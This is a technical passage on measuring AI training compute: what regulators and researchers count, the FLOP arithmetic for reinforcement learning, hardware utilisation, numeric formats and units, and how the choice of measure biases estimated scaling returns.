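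**Failed and exploratory runs.** The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. Casper and colleagues object to leaving out discarded branches of a project, because this would let developers hide substantial parts of their work from regulators. They concede that basic research is a grey area, since a company's experiments rarely serve only one model. Outsiders seldom know how many runs failed, so most progress studies have little choice but to leave them out. Epoch AI, for example, defines training compute as the operations needed to train the final version of a system.

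Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. The Commission counts the forward passes that generate this text, unless the data is publicly accessible. It also counts discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 go into the total, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of a usually stronger one, the teacher. Casper and colleagues say that leaving the teacher's training out of the count creates a "distillation loophole". Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which has a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. Its developers made it partly by distilling another of their models, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million doesn't include R1's training. Casper and colleagues credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting the teacher's training,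 but the final version of July 2025 explicitly leaves out the training of "parent" models, though it does count running the teacher to produce private training data.

The Commission also leaves out recomputation, in which the hardware repeats parts of the forward pass during the backward pass to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the operations per parameter per token from six to eight. Casper and colleagues would count these operations, since the hardware performs them.

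The table shows what each set of rules would count for an invented project whose developer trained its own teacher model and never released it. The totals leave out items marked "Not mentioned", which the rules don't address.

| Activity | Operations | Epoch AI | Thompson and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | European Commission | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
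| Fine-tuning | 10²⁴ | Separate column | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated architecture search | 2 × 10²⁴ | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| Generating private synthetic data | 10²⁴ | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Failed and exploratory runs | 2 × 10²⁵ | No | Not mentioned | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher | 3 × 10²⁵ | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
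| **Total** | | **4 × 10²⁴** | **7 × 10²⁴** | **5.8 × 10²⁵** | **6–8 × 10²⁴** | **5 × 10²⁴** |

The largest total is more than 14 times the smallest. Under the Commission's rules, the model's total is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, while under Casper and colleagues' rules it is almost six times the threshold. The Commission's entry for architecture search is unclear because the exclusion covers only what humans learn from experiments, and the result of an automated search goes directly into the model.

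The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, a modest requirement compared with differences of this size, but developers can miss it even when they follow the guidelines. The guidelines allow the rule of six for large dense Transformers, and a footnote defines "large" as having many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. This seems to be a mistake, because whether attention is negligible depends on the model's width, and practically every language model has more parameters than a twelfth of its context length. A developer who trained a model 4,096 wide on sequences of 100,000 tokens would pass the footnote's test and still underestimate the operations by a factor of about three.

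Casper and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to produce auditable reports with a separate figure for each activity. If developers also published these reports, researchers could add up the figures relevant to their question. SB 53 doesn't require such a breakdown. It does require California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027, so the law's scope may change.

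### The final run and the research behind it

For a few companies, outsiders can estimate how much leaving out research compute matters. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared the cost of released models' final training runs with their developers' total spending on R&D compute. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026, and Epoch AI had already estimated OpenAI's.

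| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% |

The final runs include pretraining and post-training (everything after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). The companies spent the rest of the money on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models, and other research. Counting all of it would make the figures 4 to 10 times larger.

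These shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The accounts spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years", so Epoch AI also had to guess that the reported $1 billion represented $2 billion of actual spending in 2024.

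They are also shares of spending rather than operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use hardware less efficiently than final runs, because processors stand idle between jobs or while someone looks for a bug. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations, so the final runs' share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending. Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect, because it uses hardware less efficiently than pretraining does. In their main text, Denain and Wu assume that it achieves 5–20% of the processors' rated speed, but in their appendix they assume 1–10%.

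The gap between final runs and total research also affects what a forecaster can infer from a compute figure. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can repeat the final run for a fraction of the original cost. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

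### Reinforcement learning and the operations outside the updates

In pretraining, every token the model processes contributes to an update, so the number and size of the updates determine nearly all of the operation count. In reinforcement learning, however, the model first has to generate the text it learns from. Given a prompt, such as a maths problem, it generates several answers, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. The update then makes the tokens of the better answers more likely and those of the worse answers less likely.

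Many developers use a method called GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none is better than average and the model has nothing to learn from the comparison. Developers often drop such groups, so the operations the hardware performed to generate them are not part of any update.

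Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters. Learning from it takes a forward and a backward pass, or about 6N. Many developers also run the answers through a frozen copy of the original model, the reference model, to keep the new one from drifting too far from it. That takes another 2N per token. The operations for reinforcement learning are therefore about

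**2N × tokens generated + 6N × tokens in updates + 2N × tokens through the reference model.**

When a developer keeps every answer and uses no reference model, this comes to 8N per token, the figure in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026). Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, include a reference model and get 10N. They count prompt tokens as well as answer tokens, and they count the prompt again for each answer in the group.

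GRPO requires the probability each token had when the model generated it, and some software computes this in a separate forward pass. This brings the total to 12N, according to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026). If a learned reward model scores the answers, its forward passes also add to the total. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) accounts for them by replacing N with N + R in the generation term, where R is the size of the reward model. If the reward model is as large as the model being trained, generating and scoring a token together take 4N.

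*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* also covers evolution strategies, which use no backward pass. They change the weights at random, let each altered model generate answers, and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. This takes 2N operations per token, all for generation, so a count of only forward-and-backward operations would put the training total at zero.

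### When most samples go to waste

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and the developer uses no reference model. For each update, the model generates 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, and the developer keeps 1,000 answers.

- Generation takes 2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁷ = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations.
- The update takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁶ = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The total is 5.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the update accounts for 23% of them. The usual estimate of operations per update, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the batch, would understate the total by a factor of more than four.

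The size of the error depends only on the share of tokens the developer keeps. If that share is k, each kept token takes (6 + 2/k) × N operations in total.

| Share of tokens kept | Operations per kept token | Share that belongs to updates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8N | 75% |
| 33% | 12N | 50% |
| 10% | 26N | 23% |
| 1% | 206N | 3% |

Runs on hard problems fall lower in this table. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for a developer who samples until the model finds a correct answer. If that takes 50 attempts, the accepted answer requires 100N operations per token before any learning starts. Because the success rate changes as the model improves, operations per update can change during a run, even at a fixed batch size.

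*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports token counts measured while training an 8.19-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks that involve many turns of conversation. In each of 50 batches, the model attempted 20 tasks 16 times each. The run processed 2.49 billion tokens during generation and used 0.108 billion for updates.

- Generation: 2 × 8.19 × 10⁹ × 2.49 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations
- Updates: 6 × 8.19 × 10⁹ × 0.108 × 10⁹ ≈ 5.3 × 10¹⁸ operations

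Generation thus accounts for 89% of the total and updates for 11%.

Discarded answers explain only part of this. The developers dropped groups whose answers all got the same score, but at least 8 of the 20 groups in each batch survived, so at least 40% of the attempts went into updates, compared with only 4% of the tokens. The rest of the gap probably comes from how tokens are counted in conversations. The generation count includes text the model reads as well as text it writes, and the model may reread the same history at every turn of a long conversation, whereas the update covers each conversation once. If the software stored its earlier results instead of recomputing them, the true number of operations was lower than the formula gives.

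The 6N for updates is also somewhat high here. The run used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. The frozen weights need no gradients of their own, so the update takes about 4N per token, two-thirds of the operations in a full update. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* also adjusts for LoRA, but by default it assumes that at least 85% of the operations remain. In the *Divergent Paths* run the correction hardly matters, because the updates are such a small part of the total.

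*Divergent Paths* aimed to save compute by predicting early whether an attempt would succeed and stopping some attempts before they finished. All the versions trained for the same 50 batches, but the most aggressive one used 63% fewer operations than the baseline, a saving that the number of updates doesn't reflect.

### Comparing runs by their updates

Researchers often compare reinforcement learning runs by their number of updates, usually because the software logs it. For example, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "RL training compute" to mean the number of training steps.

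*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* compares ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with methods that mix the two. One of the mixed methods, ReLIFT, takes ten times as many reinforcement learning steps as the ordinary sequence but only about 2.4 times as many total operations. ReLIFT trains for 500 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, which takes about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations at 8N per token. The ordinary sequence has only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, but its answers average 4,200 tokens instead of 3,000, and the fine-tuning beforehand takes 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, bringing its total to 3.6 × 10¹⁹.

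The same problem arises when developers combine reinforcement learning with other training. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), some runs add ordinary text to each update and others process that text beforehand. The paper warns that "matching the number of RL updates does not match total compute". It therefore counts the operations in each stage separately, using 6N per token for ordinary text and 8N per token for the model's own answers.

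Sometimes operation counts are available only for the updates. *Planner-R1* (2025) takes its figures from the training software verl, which reports how efficiently the processors ran during updates but not during generation or reference passes. The paper states that it counts only the updates. By the 10N rule, this leaves out at least 40% of the operations, and more if the developers discarded any answers. Plotting such a figure next to complete totals would make the model look more efficient than it was.

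The European Commission's guidelines have a similar ambiguity. For models without systemic risk, they define training compute as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, they use the cumulative total, which includes compute spent generating private data that the developer later discards. The guidelines don't specify how to treat rollouts. On a strict reading, the narrower definition would cover only the updates in the *Divergent Paths* run, or 5.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, while the broader one would cover all 4.6 × 10¹⁹, almost nine times as many.

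### How much of training is reinforcement learning

None of this would change a model's total by much if reinforcement learning were a tiny part of training, as it was for a long time. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, but this has been changing as developers rely more on distillation, synthetic data and training for reasoning.

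Figures for recent commercial models are mostly guesses. In its study of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training behind the company's first reasoning models, from o1 to an early version of o3, took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the models they started from. The range is so wide mainly because outsiders didn't know the actual amount.

Shen and colleagues tested what share of a training budget should go to reinforcement learning. They trained small language models on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on worked examples, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They varied the length of both pretraining and reinforcement learning to find the best split for each total budget. With a model of 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. A weak model gains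 little from reinforcement learning, so extra pretraining is more useful until the model plays reasonably well.

That result holds when the model gets one attempt per puzzle. When it got 16 attempts and needed only one success, reinforcement learning helped much less, and extra pretraining was often the better use of compute. Chess puzzles are also a narrow test, with exact answers and a vocabulary of 81 tokens, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial models. If reinforcement learning's best share of compute also rises with the budget in commercial models, a count that leaves it out will omit a growing part of the total as models get larger.

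## Measuring compute from hardware and time

Many developers don't publish the parameter and token counts that an operation count needs, but some will say which processors they used and for how long. Those facts give the hardware burden:

**hardware burden = number of processors × rated speed × training time**

Rated speed is the maximum FLOP/s on the manufacturer's data sheet, so the hardware burden is the number of operations the processors could have performed at full speed. Thompson and colleagues use it in some of their regressions. Real runs fall well short of it. The share of rated speed that training achieves is the utilisation, which turns the burden into an estimate of operations:

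**total training operations ≈ hardware burden × utilisation**

Epoch AI uses ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI, as an example. OpenAI trained a version called iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one V100 (an NVIDIA processor) running for 2,500 days. A V100 is rated at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

- Hardware burden: 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ = 2.7 × 10²² operations
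- At 30% utilisation: 8.1 × 10²¹ operations

OpenAI provided only the figure of 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, because a large company was training the model in 2020, and 30% hardware utilization. At 50% utilization, the total would be 1.35 × 10²² operations.

### Why processors fall short of their rated speed

A processor must fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and the fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022), in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, timed separate parts of a network on one processor. For the same number of operations, some calculations took about ten times as long as others. Normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, was especially slow because it moves a lot of data for little arithmetic.

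They also timed a forward pass of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Splitting its weight matrices into smaller ones greatly reduced the operation count but made the network slower. Removing the normalisation made the network much faster but hardly changed the count.

In large runs, processors also have to exchange results for every update. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a normalisation routine that took up so much of each processor that communication between processors stalled. A different routine shortened each update by 10%, which raises utilisation by about a ninth with no change in the operation count.

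Hardware failures also lengthen training. Reflection pretrained Beam, a mixture-of-experts language model, on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 processors for 21.9 days. The run was interrupted 103 times, and a typical restart lost about an hour, mostly because training speed recovered slowly. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into updates that the final model retains, a share that Reflection calls goodput. The remaining time includes 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else. Such losses vary a lot between developers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a failure every three hours reduced utilisation by only 1% when Meta trained Llama 3.

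Epoch AI measured utilisation of 30–75% for image classifiers on single processors, and its guide gives 30–50% as typical of large distributed runs. For language models, Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. Beam's pretraining reached 21% when running smoothly and averaged 18% including the slow periods after restarts. An outsider who assumed a typical value would have greatly overestimated the compute Beam's pretraining used.

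### Operations the model needs and operations the hardware performs

Published utilisation figures are not all based on the same operations. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) distinguishes model FLOPs, the operations a forward and backward pass require on any hardware, from hardware FLOPs, the operations the processors actually perform. Dividing each by the training time and the rated speed gives model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) and hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU).

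MFU and HFU differ because of recomputation. When the hardware repeats the whole forward pass to save memory, it performs eight operations for every six that training requires, so a run with an MFU of 30% has an HFU of 40%. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* proposes a method that repeats much less. With this method, the ratio of hardware to model operations is about 1 + s/(6h), where s is the sequence length and h is the model's width. For a sequence length of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, recomputation adds only 3% to the required operations.

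Multiplying the hardware burden by MFU gives a total comparable with an operation count. HFU gives a total up to a third higher for the same run. The European Commission asks for "GPU utilisation" but leaves out recomputation, so MFU is the appropriate figure there too. Monitoring software often uses the same term for the share of time in which the processor was doing anything at all, which can be close to 100% in a run with a low MFU.

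Even MFU has no single formula. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, includes attention in its operation count, whereas Reflection leaves it out. The omission is only about 2% for Beam's pretraining. But Reflection reports an MFU of 7.7% for a later stage with a 512,000-token context, and some of that drop may come from leaving attention out of the count.

*CCL-Bench 1.0* also measures time differently on different hardware. For GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual processors for AI), it divides the number of operations by the duration of the whole training step. For TPUs, Google's own processors, it divides by the time spent on events that include those operations. Time spent waiting therefore lowers only the GPU figure.

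### Checking one method against the other

When a developer publishes enough detail, a researcher can estimate the total both ways. OpenAI did this as a consistency check in its 2018 study. For the estimates based on processor time, it usually assumed utilisation of 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs (ordinary computer processors). The table shows both estimates for five of these cases, in petaflop/s-days. Seq2Seq is a translation system, DeepSpeech2 recognises speech, and Neural Architecture Search is the search over 12,800 networks described earlier.

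| System | Operation count | Processor time | Time ÷ count | Assumed utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 | 33% |
| VGG | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.22 | 33% |
| Seq2Seq | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 | 33% |
| DeepSpeech2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 50% |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.41 | 33% |

Four of the five pairs of estimates agree to within 25%, and the fifth differs by 41%. The estimates from processor time are 11% higher on average (geometric mean).

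Two of the published figures don't follow from the inputs OpenAI lists. VGG's processor time should be 0.10, which lowers its ratio to 1.03. The operation count for Seq2Seq should be 0.13, which lowers its ratio to 0.72. With these corrections, the ratios run from 0.72 to 1.41, still well within the factor of two or three OpenAI was aiming for.

This agreement somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the assumed utilisation varies. OpenAI usually assumed 33% but departed from this where it had more specific information, and it used 50% for DeepSpeech2. At 33%, the DeepSpeech2 estimate from processor time would have been 0.16, almost 50% below the operation count. The operation counts imply that actual utilisation was about 63% for DeepSpeech2 and 23% for the architecture search, so assuming 33% for the architecture search would give an estimate 40% too high. OpenAI warned that the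 method "can easily be off by a factor of 2", and Erben and colleagues report that a later comparison found differences of up to a factor of 2.

The compute figure in "Attention Is All You Need" is high because it assumes almost full utilisation. The paper multiplies eight processors by 3.5 days and 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is close to each processor's rated speed, to get 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. This figure is therefore nearly a hardware burden. The corrected operation count is 9.3 × 10¹⁸, or 40% of that figure, which is a normal level of utilisation.

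### A recent run, estimated twice

*Beam Model Technical Report* contains enough detail to repeat the check on a 2026 model. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection rates each GB300 at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

- Operation count: 6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 23.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴
- Hardware burden: 6,144 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 21.9 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵
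- Burden × 18% utilisation × 77% goodput ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴

The two estimates of operations differ by 9%. This comparison mainly checks that the reported figures are consistent, because Reflection calculates its MFU with the same rule of six operations per parameter per token. It also shows that the goodput correction matters, since the 18% MFU applies only to the time when the processors were executing updates. Applying it to all 21.9 days would give 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 41% above the count.

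Someone who knew only the hardware and the dates might have assumed 40% utilisation and estimated 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the operation count and just over the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The number of processors also depends on whether spares are included. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less important jobs. Counting the spares would raise the hardware burden by 12.5%.

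Hardware is the best available evidence of the compute used in Beam's main reinforcement learning campaign. The campaign occupied about 10,500 GB300s for about four weeks, a burden of roughly 5.7 × 10²⁵, more than twice that of pretraining. At least 80% of those processors were generating text rather than training on it. Denain and Wu's assumptions about utilisation in reinforcement learning range from 1% to 20%, which would put the campaign between 6 × 10²³ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. It may therefore have taken from less than a fifth to more than three times as many operations as pretraining.

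Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it covers any training technique, including searches and other procedures that a simple formula would miss, and doesn't require developers to reveal their architecture or data. However, it can't show which technique used which operations. The two recommendations are compatible because developers can measure their own utilisation, which outside researchers generally can't do.

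### Petaflop/s-days, GPU-hours, dollars and energy

A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Epoch AI's guide rounds this up to 10²⁰, which is 16% too high for exact conversions. The unit always represents the same number of operations, but readers have to check whether a figure refers to operations performed, as OpenAI's figures do, or to the hardware's rated capacity.

Developers can easily record GPU-hours, but the totals are hard for others to compare. The European Commission converts two reported totals into operations, assuming 50% utilisation. Training an image model for 200,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's A100 took an estimated 10²³ operations, while training a language model for 370,000 GPU-hours on the newer H100 took an estimated 6.5 × 10²³. The language model used less than twice as many GPU-hours but about six times as many operations.

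The gap widens quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rated speed of each chip in the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6-fold per year between 2019 and 2025. Training AlexNet took about 264 GPU-hours in 2012. A single GB300, at its rated 16-bit speed, reaches the same hardware burden in 11 minutes.

One way to compare different processors is to convert them all to a standard chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's rated 8-bit speed by that of an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This number measures capacity, so you have to multiply it by time to describe a training run, and the result is still a hardware burden.

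The conversion to H100 equivalents also depends on the number format. By 16-bit or 8-bit ratings, a GB300 equals about 2.3 H100s. If each chip is rated in its fastest format, 4-bit for the GB300 and 8-bit for the H100, a GB300 equals about 6.8 H100s.

Rated speed doesn't fully describe what a chip can do. Pilz and colleagues note that NVIDIA's H20 has a seventh of the H100's raw computing power but can run some trained models about as well, because its memory is fast. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while rated 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

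The dollar cost of a training run depends heavily on the accounting method. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the run cost only $40 million in energy and amortised hardware. The amortised cost is the value the hardware loses during the run. In the paper's model, hardware loses about 28% of its value per year, so 90 days on a new $30,000 chip cost about $2,400, excluding servers, networking and energy. Estimates from cloud rental prices were about twice the amortised costs. All three methods give similar growth, about 2.4- to 2.5-fold per year, so mixing them within one dataset is a greater danger than choosing the wrong one.

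A dollar also buys more computation each year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly sold AI chips rose by 49% per year from 2023 to 2025, after adjusting for inflation. It rose by about 6% per year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of chips took over. The price also depends on the buyer. Epoch AI values Google's TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay NVIDIA, so Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300.

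**Energy.** Epoch AI estimates the power used in training by multiplying the chips' rated power by their number, then by 1.82 to include the rest of the servers and by 1.08 to include cooling and other losses in a 2025 data centre. A 700-watt H100 then counts as about 1,380 watts. This estimate is based on the number and type of chips, so multiplying it by time adds little information to the hardware burden. A meter reading would add more, but Bartoldson and colleagues caution that developers can trade power against training time even on the same hardware. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt in the leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34-fold per year.

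The last column of this table shows what happens if those annual trends continue for five years.

| Unit | What it holds constant | What drifts | Rated operations per unit after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petaflop/s-day | Number of operations | Nothing | Unchanged |
| GPU-hour | Processors and time | Speed of each processor | 10 times as many |
| H100-equivalent-hour | Rated speed in one format | Usable share of that speed | Unchanged |
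| Dollar, adjusted for inflation | Spending | Chip prices and speeds | 7 times as many |
| Kilowatt-hour | Electricity | Performance per watt | 4 times as many |

The rates come from different sets of chips and different years, so the exact factors matter less than the direction of the effect. Growth measured in GPU-hours, dollars or kilowatt-hours will be slower than growth measured in operations for the same training runs.

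### 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

Processors can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Fewer bits make each number less precise but faster to move and multiply, and a chip's rated speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves.

Suppose a training run takes 30 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The developer repeats it on the same chips in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the rated speed, and it takes 20 days. Both runs perform the same number of operations. The second run's utilisation is 60% by the 16-bit rating and 30% by the 8-bit rating. A researcher who multiplies chip time by rated speed and still assumes 40% utilisation will therefore get a total that is a third too low with the 16-bit rating, or a third too high with the 8-bit rating.

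Researchers often have to guess the number format. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) could identify it for only 272 of 837 notable models. The guess can affect the compute estimate more than the utilisation does. In the averages Epoch AI suggests for processors of unknown type, the 16-bit speed for 2021 is 5.7 times the 32-bit speed. Data sheets also list a higher speed that applies only when the chip can skip weights set to zero. Ordinary training doesn't skip them, so the "dense" rating is the right one.

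In May 2025, Epoch AI expected 8-bit training to become standard by around 2028 if it spread at the same pace as earlier formats. Large developers seem to be ahead of that schedule. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes 8-bit training as "now widely adopted", and Epoch AI understands it to be widely used at major AI labs. But it isn't universal. Reflection pretrained Beam mainly in 16-bit arithmetic and used 8-bit and 4-bit versions to run the finished model.

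There is less public evidence for 4-bit training. NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the longest publicly documented 4-bit run at the time. A year later, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared 4-bit methods on medium-sized models and left open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs.

A "4-bit run" also uses higher-precision arithmetic for some operations. NVIDIA kept 16% of the linear layers (those that multiply by a weight matrix) in 16-bit arithmetic, along with attention and several other components. The GB300 is rated six times as fast in 4-bit as in 16-bit. If 84% of the operations run six times as fast and the rest run at the 16-bit speed, the whole calculation is 3.3 times as fast. A researcher who used the 4-bit rating with an ordinary utilisation rate would then overestimate the number of operations by about 80%.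 Erben and colleagues recommend using the rating for the smallest format when jobs in different formats share a processor, accepting that this may overstate the total. This is a cautious choice for a regulator, but it would bias a study of trends.

### Whether to weight operations by precision

Epoch AI and the European Commission count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Other measures, such as total processing performance (TPP), give more weight to operations with more bits. TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip that performs twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second has the same TPP in both formats. Epoch AI uses TPP for its figures on performance per dollar. US export controls on AI chips have also used TPP for their thresholds, and the think tank IFP says the H100 exceeded them almost tenfold.

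The weighting works less well for newer chips. The GB300 is six times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but the number of bits falls only fourfold, so its TPP is 50% higher in 4-bit. Pilz and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing supercomputers at their 16-bit speed. They acknowledge that this omits developers' gains from moving to lower precision, but using each machine's fastest format would have rated early-2020s systems by 8-bit speeds that few developers were using for training.

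Weighting operations by their number of bits would halve a training run's total if a developer moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, even if the model came out the same. NVIDIA trained the same 12-billion-parameter network in 4-bit and in mainly 8-bit arithmetic. The 4-bit version ended with a loss slightly more than 1.5% higher. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit version, and about three percentage points lower on coding. The operations were nearly as useful at half the number of bits, so an unweighted count is the better guide to what the model gained from training. However, an unweighted count doesn't show that 4-bit operations require less memory and processor time.

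## How the choice changes the estimated return to compute

Operations per pass, operations per update and total operations usually grow at different rates, so the same models give a different estimated return to compute on each measure. A researcher can often predict the difference from how developers divide extra compute between larger networks and more training.

### Converting one slope into another

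Suppose that error falls as a power of total training operations, C:

**error ∝ C^(−β)**

The implied polynomial degree is then 1/β. Let m be a smaller measure, such as operations per pass, that also grows as a power of the total:

**m ∝ C^γ**

If γ is 0.5, a model with 100 times the total operations has 10 times the operations per pass. Solving for C gives C ∝ m^(1/γ), and putting that into the first relation gives

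**error ∝ m^(−β/γ)**

The slope on m is therefore −β/γ, and the implied degree is γ/β, which is the degree on total operations multiplied by γ. When γ is below 1, the degree on m is lower and compute looks more productive, because the same fall in error goes with a smaller rise in m.

With a degree of 12 on total operations and γ = 0.5, the degree on operations per pass is 6. Halving the error takes 4,096 times the total operations but only 64 times the operations per pass. Both figures are correct because the model also trains on 64 times as many examples. Training cost depends on total operations, so a model with half the error of a million-dollar one would cost about $4 billion. A budget based on operations per pass would wrongly put it at $64 million.

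The per-pass slope also doesn't measure the effect of enlarging only the network. Many scaling studies write the loss as a sum of two terms, one that shrinks with model size and one that shrinks with data. The terms are equal if they have the same exponent and the developer has divided compute optimally between model size and data. In the example, increasing both model size and data 64-fold would halve both terms, and so halve the loss. Increasing only model size 64-fold would halve one term, so the loss would fall by a quarter.

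### When the measures are only loosely related

The conversion assumes that m and C are closely related. In real samples, some developers train small networks for a long time and others train large ones briefly, so models with the same total training operations can differ widely in operations per pass.

Suppose error depends only on total operations, and the scatter in m is unrelated to anything else that affects error. A least-squares line of log(error) on log(m) then has the slope

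**−(β/γ) × R²**

where R² is the squared correlation between log(m) and log(C). Scatter makes the line flatter and raises the implied degree to γ/(β × R²). With a degree of 12 on total operations and γ = 0.5, the results are:

| R² between the two measures | Implied degree on m |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 24 |

At an R² of 0.5, the per-pass regression gives the same degree as the regression on total operations because two large effects cancel out. A researcher who ran both might wrongly conclude that the choice of measure doesn't matter. When R² is below 0.5, the per-pass regression makes compute look less productive than the regression on total operations does.

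If both measures are available for some of the models, the researcher can regress log(C) on log(m) and multiply the slope by −β to get the expected slope on m, which accounts for the scatter. Regressing log(m) on log(C) and inverting the slope instead gives −β/γ, which does not account for the scatter.

The assumption about the scatter can also fail. For example, if developers who train unusually large networks for their budget also have better data, the estimated effect of network size in the regression on operations per pass will include some of the benefit of the data, and no value of γ corrects for that.

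### Fixed data, Kaplan's rule and the Chinchilla rule

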